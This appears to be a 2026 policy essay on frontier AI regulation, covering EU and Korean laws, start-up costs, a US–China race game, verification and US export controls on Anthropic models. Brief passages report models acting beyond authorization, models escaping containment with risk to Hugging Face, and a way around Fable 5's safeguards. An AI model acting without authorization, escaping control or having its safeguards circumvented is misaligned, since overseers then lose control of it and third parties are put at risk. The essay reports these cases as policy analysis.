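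According to InfoCom's *Νέα αντιπαράθεση Apple και ΕΕ για το Siri AI και τον DMA* (2026), Commission spokesperson Ricardo Cardoso replied that nothing in the Digital Markets Act stops Apple from launching new products and that Apple had not developed a compliant solution. Whoever is right, AI safety rules were not the obstacle, since Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* says that Europeans would get the same assistant on Macs, where the AI Act also applies.

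Data protection law has a broader effect on chatbots because developers train them on personal data. In 2024 Meta withheld some Llama models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation, but its dispute was mainly about training on Europeans' posts. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reported research that found a wider slowdown.

No law required the delays most clearly connected to frontier safety. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and the company had to weigh this against unauthorized behavior. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). A mandatory test would have added little delay in a case like this, because the company was already waiting.

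### Start-ups and fixed costs

The best-known evidence on small firms comes from South Korea. Startup Alliance, which supports start-ups, surveyed 101 Korean AI start-ups and published the results in December 2025, a month before the AI Basic Act took effect. According to 아시아경제's *98% of AI Startups "Unprepared for AI Basic Act"*, only 2% had a plan and were preparing, 48.5% knew about the law but had not done enough, and 48.5% did not know the details and had not prepared.

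The start-ups worried mainly about general rules. When asked which provision would restrict them most, 27.7% chose a certification system for reliability and safety, 23.8% the transparency of datasets, 17.8% the rules for high-risk AI, and 15.8% the labeling of AI-generated content. All four are separate from the law's duty for models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The Future Society estimates that a model of that size required an investment of about €2 billion in 2023, far beyond an ordinary start-up's means.

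A lack of preparation also doesn't show that a law did harm. Dutch businesses were about as unprepared for the EU's AI Act. *SMEs are aware of the possible impact, but do not act*, from the Netherlands Chamber of Commerce (KVK), found that half did not know the law and only 2–3% were actively preparing. Small firms may put off reading a new law until they have to.

Still, the Korean complaints describe real burdens. 아시아경제 reported in January that one start-up's only policy employee had to work through 420 pages of rules and guidance and could do little else. Jeong Ju-yeon of Startup Alliance expected start-ups to assume from the beginning that the law would treat their products as "high-impact", and to develop them more cautiously. The law uses that term for AI in sensitive fields such as health care and lending. Mok (2026) adds in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* that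 the ministry can take 30 days to decide whether a product is high-impact, and 30 more if needed, which could delay launches.

The uncertainty continued after the law took effect. By late September the government's support desk had received 461 online questions, 212 of them about transparency duties, according to the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times. These figures show confusion about labeling but do not measure how many start-ups closed, lost investors or dropped a product.

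Compute and revenue thresholds exempt small firms from the duties placed on frontier developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that companies that can afford the largest training runs can also afford the scrutiny. Only a few companies carry out such runs, once or twice a year. A start-up that builds a tutoring app on another company's model stays below the thresholds. It may even benefit from rules for the model's developer, which knows more about the model's flaws. The Future Society noted that some European start-ups and small businesses opposed exempting general-purpose models from the AI Act.

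A fixed threshold covers more companies as computing becomes cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, up from about 30 in early 2025. Unless the Commission raises the threshold, the duties will gradually reach companies much smaller than Google. California and New York limit this problem with a revenue test, which the EU and South Korea lack.

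Critics also object that fixed costs favor incumbents, and The Future Society's own figures support them, with compliance taking a share of investment about 19 times larger for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP than for one trained with 10²⁶. *Automated Compliance* (2026) proposes that some regulations take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work, which would help smaller firms. This approach suits paperwork requirements better than frontier safety rules, because a dangerous model might arrive before the software that makes compliance cheap.

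For frontier developers, though, computing costs are a much higher barrier than regulation. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). A challenger that can raise this much is unlikely to give up over a compliance bill of a few million dollars. A slow or unpredictable approval process would be a greater threat, since a challenger with one product has less revenue to cover its expenses while it waits.

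### What the GDPR did to investment and apps

Because AI laws are so new, economists often point to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018. Its effects are evidence about AI laws only by analogy.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, a 2018 working paper by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. The study covered only the first months under the law, when some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would apply it.

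In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the apps that left had few users, but they estimated that the drop in new apps would eventually reduce the benefit consumers got from the store by about a third. The study relies heavily on timing, so other changes Google made to its store in 2018 could have affected the result.

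The GDPR also appears to have helped large companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors just after the law took effect, and that the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated.

These studies are a serious warning about general AI rules, which can also burden thousands of small firms with duties they find hard to interpret, but they are a poor guide to frontier rules. A two-person company with a flashlight app had to comply with the GDPR, whereas most of SB 53's duties apply only to large developers. Frontier rules could have a similar effect only if they raised the price or delayed the release of the models that small firms build on.

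### Moving abroad

Most evidence that AI rules drive companies away consists of predictions. The *AI Act Impact Survey* (appliedAI, December 2022), published while the Act was still a draft, quoted a French industry representative who said affected companies were considering leaving the EU. The survey covered 113 European AI start-ups and a number of investors. According to KI Verband, the German AI association, 73% of the investors expected the Act to make European start-ups less competitive. Neither the start-ups nor the investors could know what the final law would require, and both had an interest in a lighter one.

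Moving abroad would also do little to help a company escape these rules. The AI Act applies to anyone who sells a model in the EU, and ZDNet Korea reported that a Korean official told start-ups the AI Basic Act would still cover them if they moved abroad and served Korean users. A company can avoid the duties only by giving up the market. However, rules that depend on location can drive activity abroad. Mok describes how foreign internet companies moved servers out of South Korea to avoid network charges that applied only there. A licensing rule for training runs could push data centers abroad too, unless it also covered models trained elsewhere.

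Korean companies worry that foreign rivals will escape the rules. Large foreign developers must appoint a representative in South Korea, but people in the industry told Seoul Shinmun, a South Korean newspaper, that this person might only pass messages to headquarters. If so, the rules could weaken domestic companies even if none of them moves abroad.

SB 53, a disclosure law with a maximum fine of $1 million, did not cause a rapid exodus of AI companies from California. When Governor Newsom signed it, his office counted 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies in the state, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco. But California's lead is much older than the law and owes a great deal to the investors, universities and engineers who were already there. A law that let the state block models might affect companies' decisions more.

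### Other explanations for Europe's lag

Europe fell behind in frontier AI before the AI Act could have caused it. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, nearly three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The GDPR and the expectation of further rules may have discouraged some earlier investment, but several other causes are at least as plausible.

The most obvious gap is in capital. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in Britain. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites an Epoch AI calculation that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold annually since 2020, so the gap matters more each year.

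Electricity prices also put Europe at a disadvantage. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs 130 to 180 megawatts, and Mario Draghi's 2024 report to the Commission on European competitiveness found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. Draghi also blamed Europe's fragmented market, where growing companies must deal with different languages, national laws and investors. Almost 30% of the European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. The AI Act came too late to explain those moves, but Draghi did count European regulation, including the GDPR and the AI Act, among the obstacles to innovation.

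Britain, Japan and India have all declined to impose binding duties on frontier developers, but they have not done better than the EU. None of them has an independent developer that competes with OpenAI or Anthropic, while France, an EU member, has Mistral. Because Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, comparing it with the EU gives better evidence about the effects of the AI Act than about those of data protection law.

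China is the best evidence that a mandatory check before launch need not stifle an industry. Chinese developers now make many of the world's most widely used open-weight models, although they have had to file their public chatbots with regulators since 2023. But the filing requirement does little to restrict the development of stronger models, and Chinese companies face little competition at home from American chatbots, which are not officially available there. They might also have grown faster without the filing rules, which delayed several chatbots in 2023.

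Differences between countries' rules add a burden that a single strict law would not. ZDNet Korea reported a Korean economist's warning that a company complying with the AI Basic Act would still have to meet separate requirements in Europe and in individual American states. Amazon's cloud division complained in October that differing national rules discourage investment in AI, according to 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*. The division recommended building on international standards and praised South Korea for putting guidance before punishment in the law's first year.

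### Do safeguards make people use AI?

Some supporters of regulation claim that it helps the economy. The British Commons committee that wants a new regulator argues that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, and that the summer's incidents damaged that trust. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), calculates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the committee also expects safeguards to give small businesses in particular the confidence to adopt AI. The South Korean government similarly says that its law will create a "foundation for trust" and help the country become a leader in AI.

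Independent checks could plausibly make buyers more willing to adopt frontier models. A hospital or a small manufacturer cannot test a frontier model for itself, so it may refuse to buy one unless somebody independent has checked it. Buyers of aircraft and medical devices routinely rely on such checks.

For AI, the evidence is much weaker than the claim. The £400 billion figure comes from estimates of how much AI could raise productivity, and does not measure how much of that gain depends on regulation. Surveys show that people want rules, but that many use AI without trusting it. In a 2025 study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 70% of respondents thought AI regulation was necessary and 46% were willing to trust AI systems, yet 66% used AI regularly.

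Businesses may be more careful than individuals, because they are liable for mistakes. But a company choosing a model usually worries about wrong answers, leaked data and who pays when something goes wrong. General AI rules and liability law address these problems more directly than testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. Frontier rules could still protect adoption by preventing a disaster that would turn the public against AI, though nobody can measure this benefit before such a disaster happens.

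Governments could test the claim by comparing how quickly similar businesses adopt AI before and after a law takes effect, or in neighboring countries with different laws. South Korea would be a good place to start because its rules took effect on a single date and its government already collects companies' questions about them.

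## Whether a race makes precaution futile

Someone who thinks a safety test is worth a month's delay may still oppose it if a rival country will not wait. The argument is that if the United States holds back a dangerous model, China will build the same model anyway. The delay would then only postpone the danger slightly, and China would gain the economic and military power that the United States gave up.

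American politicians use this argument against rules that vary widely in strictness. House speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that a moratorium on AI development would make the country lose its edge over China (Qi 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts" (80,000 Hours, *China’s AI runs on American chips*). When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Sacks said it showed that the country could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation (NDTV, *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*). A moratorium could last for years, but the tests in most proposals would take weeks.

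### A two-country game

Suppose two countries each choose whether to test their frontier models or rush them out. The numbers are illustrative. The countries compete for a prize of 100, which they split equally if they make the same choice. If only one rushes, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The chance of catastrophe is 2% if neither rushes, 10% if one does and 20% if both do. A catastrophe destroys the prize, and each country loses a further amount, C.

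A country's expected payoff is its share of the prize times the chance of avoiding catastrophe, minus C times the chance of catastrophe.

| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Country tests** | 0.98 × 50 − 0.02C = 49 − 0.02C | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1C = 18 − 0.1C |
| **Country rushes** | 0.9 × 80 − 0.1C = 72 − 0.1C | 0.8 × 50 − 0.2C = 40 − 0.2C |

If the rival tests, rushing is better when 72 − 0.1C > 49 − 0.02C, that is, when C is below 23 / 0.08 = 287.5. If the rival rushes, rushing is better when 40 − 0.2C > 18 − 0.1C, that is, when C is below 22 / 0.1 = 220.

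When C is below 220, each country does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Both therefore rush, although both would gain by agreeing to test. With C at 100, for example, each gets 20 when both rush, but would get 47 if both tested. When C is above 287.5, each country does better by testing, even if it tests alone. Between these values, each country does better by doing the opposite of the other. If China is certain to rush, the United States should test, because a second country rushing would add too much risk.

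The race argument therefore depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the prize. When C is 220, the additional loss to each country is a little more than twice the whole prize. Someone who thinks AI could cause human extinction would set C much higher.

Defenders of the argument could object that the game assumes one country's testing halves the risk, from 20% to 10%. If the risk is instead 20% whenever either country rushes, a country facing a rival that rushes gets 16 − 0.2C by testing and 40 − 0.2C by rushing, so it should rush however terrible a catastrophe would be. But if its rival tests, it should test too once C is above about 83. Each country would then be willing to test if it could be sure the other was testing. A verified agreement is therefore more valuable if testing alone is futile.

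The split of the prize matters just as much. If a country that rushed alone won 55 instead of 80, each country should test whenever C was above 6.25, whatever its rival did. The case for testing therefore depends heavily on how much power a short delay would transfer.

### What a lead buys

The game allows only two choices, but a developer can also give up safety a little at a time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this gradual choice in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

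A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows its own or anyone else's capability, all n teams choose the same level of safety. The chance of disaster is then

1 − μ / (e × n),

or zero if μ is at least e × n. With two teams and both μ and e at 1, the chance is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces it to zero.

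In a model of an AI race where every team's capability is public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. This supports the American view that a larger lead allows more caution. But halving enmity raises the leader's safety level as much as doubling its lead, so a policy that widens the lead while making the rival more hostile could leave the leader no safer.

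Knowing how capable a rival is can also increase the danger. For the two teams with μ and e at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when capabilities become public, because a leader that knows its rival is close gives up more safety. This is not an argument against checking a rival's safety precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that being first matters enormously and that only the winner's safety affects the outcome. These assumptions fit a race to superintelligence better than today's market, in which several companies release stronger models every few months.

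### How far China trails

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier in April. In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models, several of them Chinese, were four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

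Kimi K3 briefly made the gap look much smaller. It ranked third on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. CAISI found K3 much weaker at hacking, although that score came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

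By late November, the gap may have been widening again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggested it could reach nine months, and reported that the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

Some better-known claims about the gap between the United States and China are harder to use. Stanford's 2026 AI Index said the gap had "effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. But a percentage difference in scores does not show how many months the weaker developer needs to catch up. Trump said in September that the United States led by at least a year, which is longer than most measurements suggest.

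Even an estimate of the lead in months can mislead. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that these estimates usually measure how long ago the frontier reached the follower's current level. The follower may need more or less time to reach today's frontier, depending on its computing power and researchers. The estimates also compare released models, but American companies use their best models internally for months before release, so their real lead may be longer.

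### How much of the lead a test would use

The 30 days in Trump's June order equal about a seventh of a seven-month lead, and the 60-day maximum in the American AI Security Act would equal more than a quarter. The EU's rules require no waiting period.

Testing a model before release also need not slow development, because a company can train its next model while officials test the current one. If officials tested every model for 30 days, each would go on sale a month later, but the delays would not add up across models.

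Delays could add up under Dario Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to build its successor. A developer that built two generations a year could lose four to six months annually, unless it used the time for other work. The race argument is much stronger against a rule like this than against a test before sale.

According to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Amodei has written that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead. That is a reason to keep delays for precautions shorter than the lead, but it does not rule out a 30-day test.

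Delaying a model's commercial release also shifts less military power to rivals than the argument implies, because the government can use the model before customers do, as the June order envisages.

### Copying and renting

According to estimates cited by 80,000 Hours, China's computing power alone would put its models about 13 months behind American ones, but they trail by only six and a half months. Much of the difference may come from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that distillation closes roughly half the gap, which would be like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. Anthropic says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. On September 8, three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities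 from American models.

Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that people exaggerate the effect of training on a frontier model's outputs. Beren accepts that this gives a developer an efficient start in reasoning, but denies that it is the main source of Chinese progress.

The dispute affects how much of its lead the United States would lose by testing models before release. A Chinese company cannot distill a model it cannot use, so keeping an American model off the market for a month also delays the copying. If the Institute for Progress is right, a delay would therefore shrink the American lead less than it first appears to. If Beren is right, Chinese developers depend less on American releases and would gain more from the delay.

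Access to chips also affects the lead. According to 80,000 Hours, American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, mostly through data centers that Chinese companies rent abroad. In November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on such rentals. Tom's Hardware reported that the Chinese developer Zhipu had allegedly postponed releases because it had less access to chips.

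A government can therefore protect its lead without giving up safety tests. 80,000 Hours points out that Sacks and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, warned that China was close behind while pushing to sell it more chips. Huang argued that these sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He may be right, but selling China more chips fits poorly with the claim that a month's delay for testing is too long.

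### Different goals

The race argument also assumes that both countries are trying to build the same thing. Since early 2026, Beijing has pushed companies to adopt AI throughout the economy, according to Outlook India. DW describes China as ahead in pricing and deployment, while Washington concentrates on leading at the frontier. ChinaTalk (2026) reported that, as of October 20, no released Chinese model was estimated to have used 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that.

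Those figures partly reflect a shortage of chips, so they do not prove that China has chosen a different goal. Moonshot almost certainly wants to compete near the frontier, since it built Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters. But if Chinese officials think that rapidly self-improving AI is still far off, they are not yet rushing to build superintelligence, and an American delay is less likely to let China build it first.

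A country several months behind can still release a dangerous model. American tests cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, but they can give software companies time to fix flaws before such a model appears, as Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview was meant to do.

Some risks do not depend on what China does. Better containment at OpenAI would have reduced the danger to Hugging Face whatever Chinese developers were doing. It is therefore hard to defend the strict claim that one country's precautions are futile.

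### Whether race talk creates the race

Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would make them comfortable with slowing down. None had a clear answer. Qian thinks fear of China has become a permanent argument against regulation, because people who want to "get ahead first" never say how far ahead is enough.

Qian also examines six common reasons for thinking that China is catching up or winning. One is that Chinese researchers are leaving the United States, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Another is that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. That would not help Chinese developers much during a short American slowdown, because electricity cannot replace the advanced chips and memory they lack.

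Describing AI development as a race can help create one, through what international relations scholars call the security dilemma. One country takes a step it considers defensive, its rival sees a threat and responds, and the first country takes the response as proof that it was right. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, this raises enmity and makes both sides less careful.

Commercial interests may also encourage talk of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* mentions large government contracts that the technology companies Palantir and Scale AI won as fear of Chinese AI grew. A company's interest in an argument is a good reason to check it, but does not make it false.

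Those who take the rivalry seriously also have evidence. After Kimi K3's release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) argued that China had shown it could close a gap quickly, even if American companies pulled ahead again. Anthropic's paper on possible outcomes in 2028 argues that democracies must lead because the countries that lead can shape the rules for AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that attackers already use Chinese models in cyberattacks.

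The rivalry between the United States and China would not end if American officials stopped calling it a race. Both governments want military and economic advantages from AI, and restrictions on selling China the most advanced chipmaking machines date from 2019. But the critics are right on the narrower point that if no lead is ever large enough, the race argument rules out every precaution, whatever new measurements of the gap show.

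### Beijing's "coordinated play"

A proposal for caution can look like an attack, as events in September 2026 showed. On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling on the AI industry to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. He also asked Washington in the essay not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to restrict the use of data centers in other countries, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

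Two days later, the state-owned China Daily called the executives' proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. China Daily compared the plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed for the state-run Global Times thought that both the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused aimed to contain China.

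Chinese officials had an obvious reason for suspicion, since Amodei wanted to slow American development while making it harder for China to catch up. He saw the two requests as connected because a larger lead would give American companies more time for safety work, but in Beijing's view they would leave China permanently behind.

But Beijing acknowledged the danger. On the day of the editorial, China released its third AI safety framework, which warned about accelerating self-improvement much as Amodei had. China Daily also called for cooperation where neither country could manage the consequences alone.

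China then proposed technology controls of its own. On October 16, its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export control list, many of them related to AI. According to ChinaTalk, a company would need a license to export the parameters or core private technology of a large model that met any of three tests:

- at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute;
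- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- a place in the global top ten for performance, usage, safety or another quality.

Only four Chinese models released since mid-2024, including Kimi K3, had passed 2 trillion parameters. The ranking test could cover many more models because the draft does not name a ranking body. Companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies immediately, before the draft became final.

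China's draft export controls exempt technology that is already public, including through open-weight releases. ChinaTalk points out that this gives developers a reason to rush out large models before the rules become final. The controls aim to protect intellectual property and state security, and they would not slow the development of models for use inside China. But officials who license exports might be able to delay a dangerous open-weight release, and China's filing rules for chatbots do not clearly allow such a delay.

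### Talks and declarations

In June 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. He described two barely controlled races, one among companies and one between the superpowers (Ferguson, 2026).

Three months later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Washington to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to begin a dialogue on risks and benefits. Trump ruled out any slowdown, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

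On November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the talks have come to pre-release rules. Each government could improve its own tests without accepting any obligation to the other.

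When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that humans should be involved in any major military decision that uses AI. Bessent said afterwards that competition would continue, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

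Wider efforts have required even less. Six countries, including France and Canada but not the United States or China, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, along with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, The Next Web reported.

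On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. Four days earlier, Trump had told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. A UN framework without the United States would leave out most frontier developers.

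### What verification would have to show

An agreement to test models can hold only if countries do not gain by cheating. In the two-country game with C at 100, a country gets 47 if both keep the agreement and 62 if it secretly rushes while its rival tests. If the rival discovers the cheating in time and rushes too, both get 20. If the probability of timely discovery is q, a country that cheats can expect 62 − 42q, which is less than 47 when q is above about 36%. Verification could therefore work without catching every violation, but it would have to catch enough of them before the cheater had won its advantage.

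Inspectors would need to know where large training runs take place. Governments can probably find the largest frontier clusters because they use so much power, but a country's developers can also train models abroad. 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers and take it home. An agreement covering only data centers in China would miss such a run.

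They would then have to confirm that a developer had tested its model, and that the model it used or sold was the one it had tested. This is harder, because companies produce many versions and run some only internally. A developer would also want proof that inspectors could not steal its parameters, and a government would not want to reveal its classified tests. A system that confirmed the precautions without disclosing each model's exact abilities would help with both problems. It would also keep rivals from learning how close they were, knowledge that made the race more dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice*.

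A cruder limit might be easier to check. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China negotiate a cap on the power capacity of new data centers. Inspectors could measure construction and electricity use without seeing any model. But the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power, so an equal cap on new capacity would preserve much of the American advantage, and China would probably ask for a larger allowance. Inspectors also couldn't tell from checking the cap whether either country had tested its models.

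Verification also has to include the right participants. Fudan University summarizes a proposal for a pause that would take effect only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions, with effective verification. This would avoid the main problem with stopping alone, but one major laboratory could block the pause by refusing to join. An agreement on testing could start on a smaller scale, with the United States and China comparing methods on models that are already public before either lets the other's inspectors examine an unreleased one.

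## What countries without frontier developers can enforce

Most countries have no company competing to build the most capable models, but they can still bar foreign developers from selling to their people. How much they can demand in return for access depends on what their market is worth to the developer. Events in 2026 showed that it also depends on what the US government lets American developers offer abroad.

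### When a developer complies

A foreign developer that faces a new rule can comply everywhere, comply only in that country, sell a reduced product there, or leave. Let P be its yearly profit from the country, K the cost of complying there, V the cost of keeping a separate version for that market, and G the profit it would lose elsewhere by applying the rule in every country. Complying is worthwhile when

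P > K + min(V, G),

and the developer complies everywhere if G is smaller than V.

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to tv3.lt's *Nauji „Anthropic“ DI modeliai*. At that rate, a country that supplied 2% of revenue would bring in about $1.4 billion a year. This example assumes the developer keeps $500 million of that after the cost of serving those customers. The other figures in the example are also illustrative and are in millions of dollars.

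| Rule | K | V | G | Developer's best response when P is 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow an outside evaluation and publish a report | 10 | 40 | 0 | Comply everywhere |
| Block answers that customers elsewhere want | 10 | 40 | 200 | Keep a separate version |
| Wait 60 days before launch | 40 | 0 | 2,000 | Launch late in that country |
| Pause a risky training run for 60 days | 10 | Impossible | 2,000 | Sell only older models there, or leave |

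A small country can get a developer to test a model or report on it fairly easily, because the developer can use the same evaluation for every market. Australia's planned duty to allow independent evaluation is an example. Changing how a company trains its models is much harder, because the company cannot pause a training run for only one country. The European Union might be able to force such a change alone if its market brought the developer more than about $2 billion a year.

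Developers will often prefer offering a reduced product to leaving a country entirely. If older models that the rule doesn't cover would still earn $300 million there, withholding the newest model costs the developer only $200 million. The developer would withhold it whenever compliance cost more than that.

The threat to close a market also has to be believable. Developers know that a government that blocks a model takes it away from its own hospitals and software companies. If the government relies on fines instead, they have to be large. South Korea's maximum of about $20,300 is less than almost any developer would spend on complying. A developer may also refuse a demand that would cost little to meet if it expects 30 other countries to make the same demand.

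### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's ability to set rules that companies follow worldwide. It works when the EU market is too valuable to leave and making one product for everyone costs less than making two. In the example, this means that G is smaller than V. In a second version of the effect, other governments copy the EU's law.

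The evidence for the first version is mixed in frontier AI. Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice publish one safety framework for all their customers and generally sell the same model everywhere, so any improvement the Code brings also benefits people outside Europe. But the EU is only partly responsible for these frameworks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published theirs before the EU's duties began in August 2025, and California now requires them too.

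Other compliance does not extend beyond Europe. Signatories send their model reports to the AI Office. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic also sent it their replies about their escaped models. Australian and Brazilian officials have no right to see any of these documents. When companies have found European law too demanding, they have often launched late there and on time elsewhere, though the laws involved were mostly on data protection and competition.

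Other legislatures have not copied the EU closely either. California, New York and South Korea all chose a compute threshold ten times the EU's, and the two US states' laws give no regulator the power to withdraw a model.

So far, the Brussels effect is plausible for documents and tests, which cost little to extend to every market. There is no good evidence that it affects decisions to release models. EU law did not cause the delays to GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.1 Astra. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described the request to limit GPT-5.6 as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch beforehand.

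### Export controls on a model

The calculation above assumes that a developer is free to accept a country's conditions, but the US government may restrict that freedom. In a June 12, 2026 letter to Anthropic, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*.

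The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the letter, which arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

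Export law usually concerns things that cross a border, such as a chip or a file of source code. When a customer in London sends Mythos a question, only the answer crosses the border back to them, and the model's parameters stay on the company's servers. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, asked what is being exported in such a case. The Commerce Department treated access to the model as an export.

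The Commerce Department relied on two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, published on Mondaq. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the department tell an individual company that it needs a license because a foreign military's intelligence service might obtain its product. The department therefore did not need to issue a general rule or consult the public.

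The legal basis is open to challenge. Mayer Brown points to three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department advised that remote use of software is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its supporters think the department lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Hoefer (2026) warned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that a series of such orders could work like a rule that nobody had debated.

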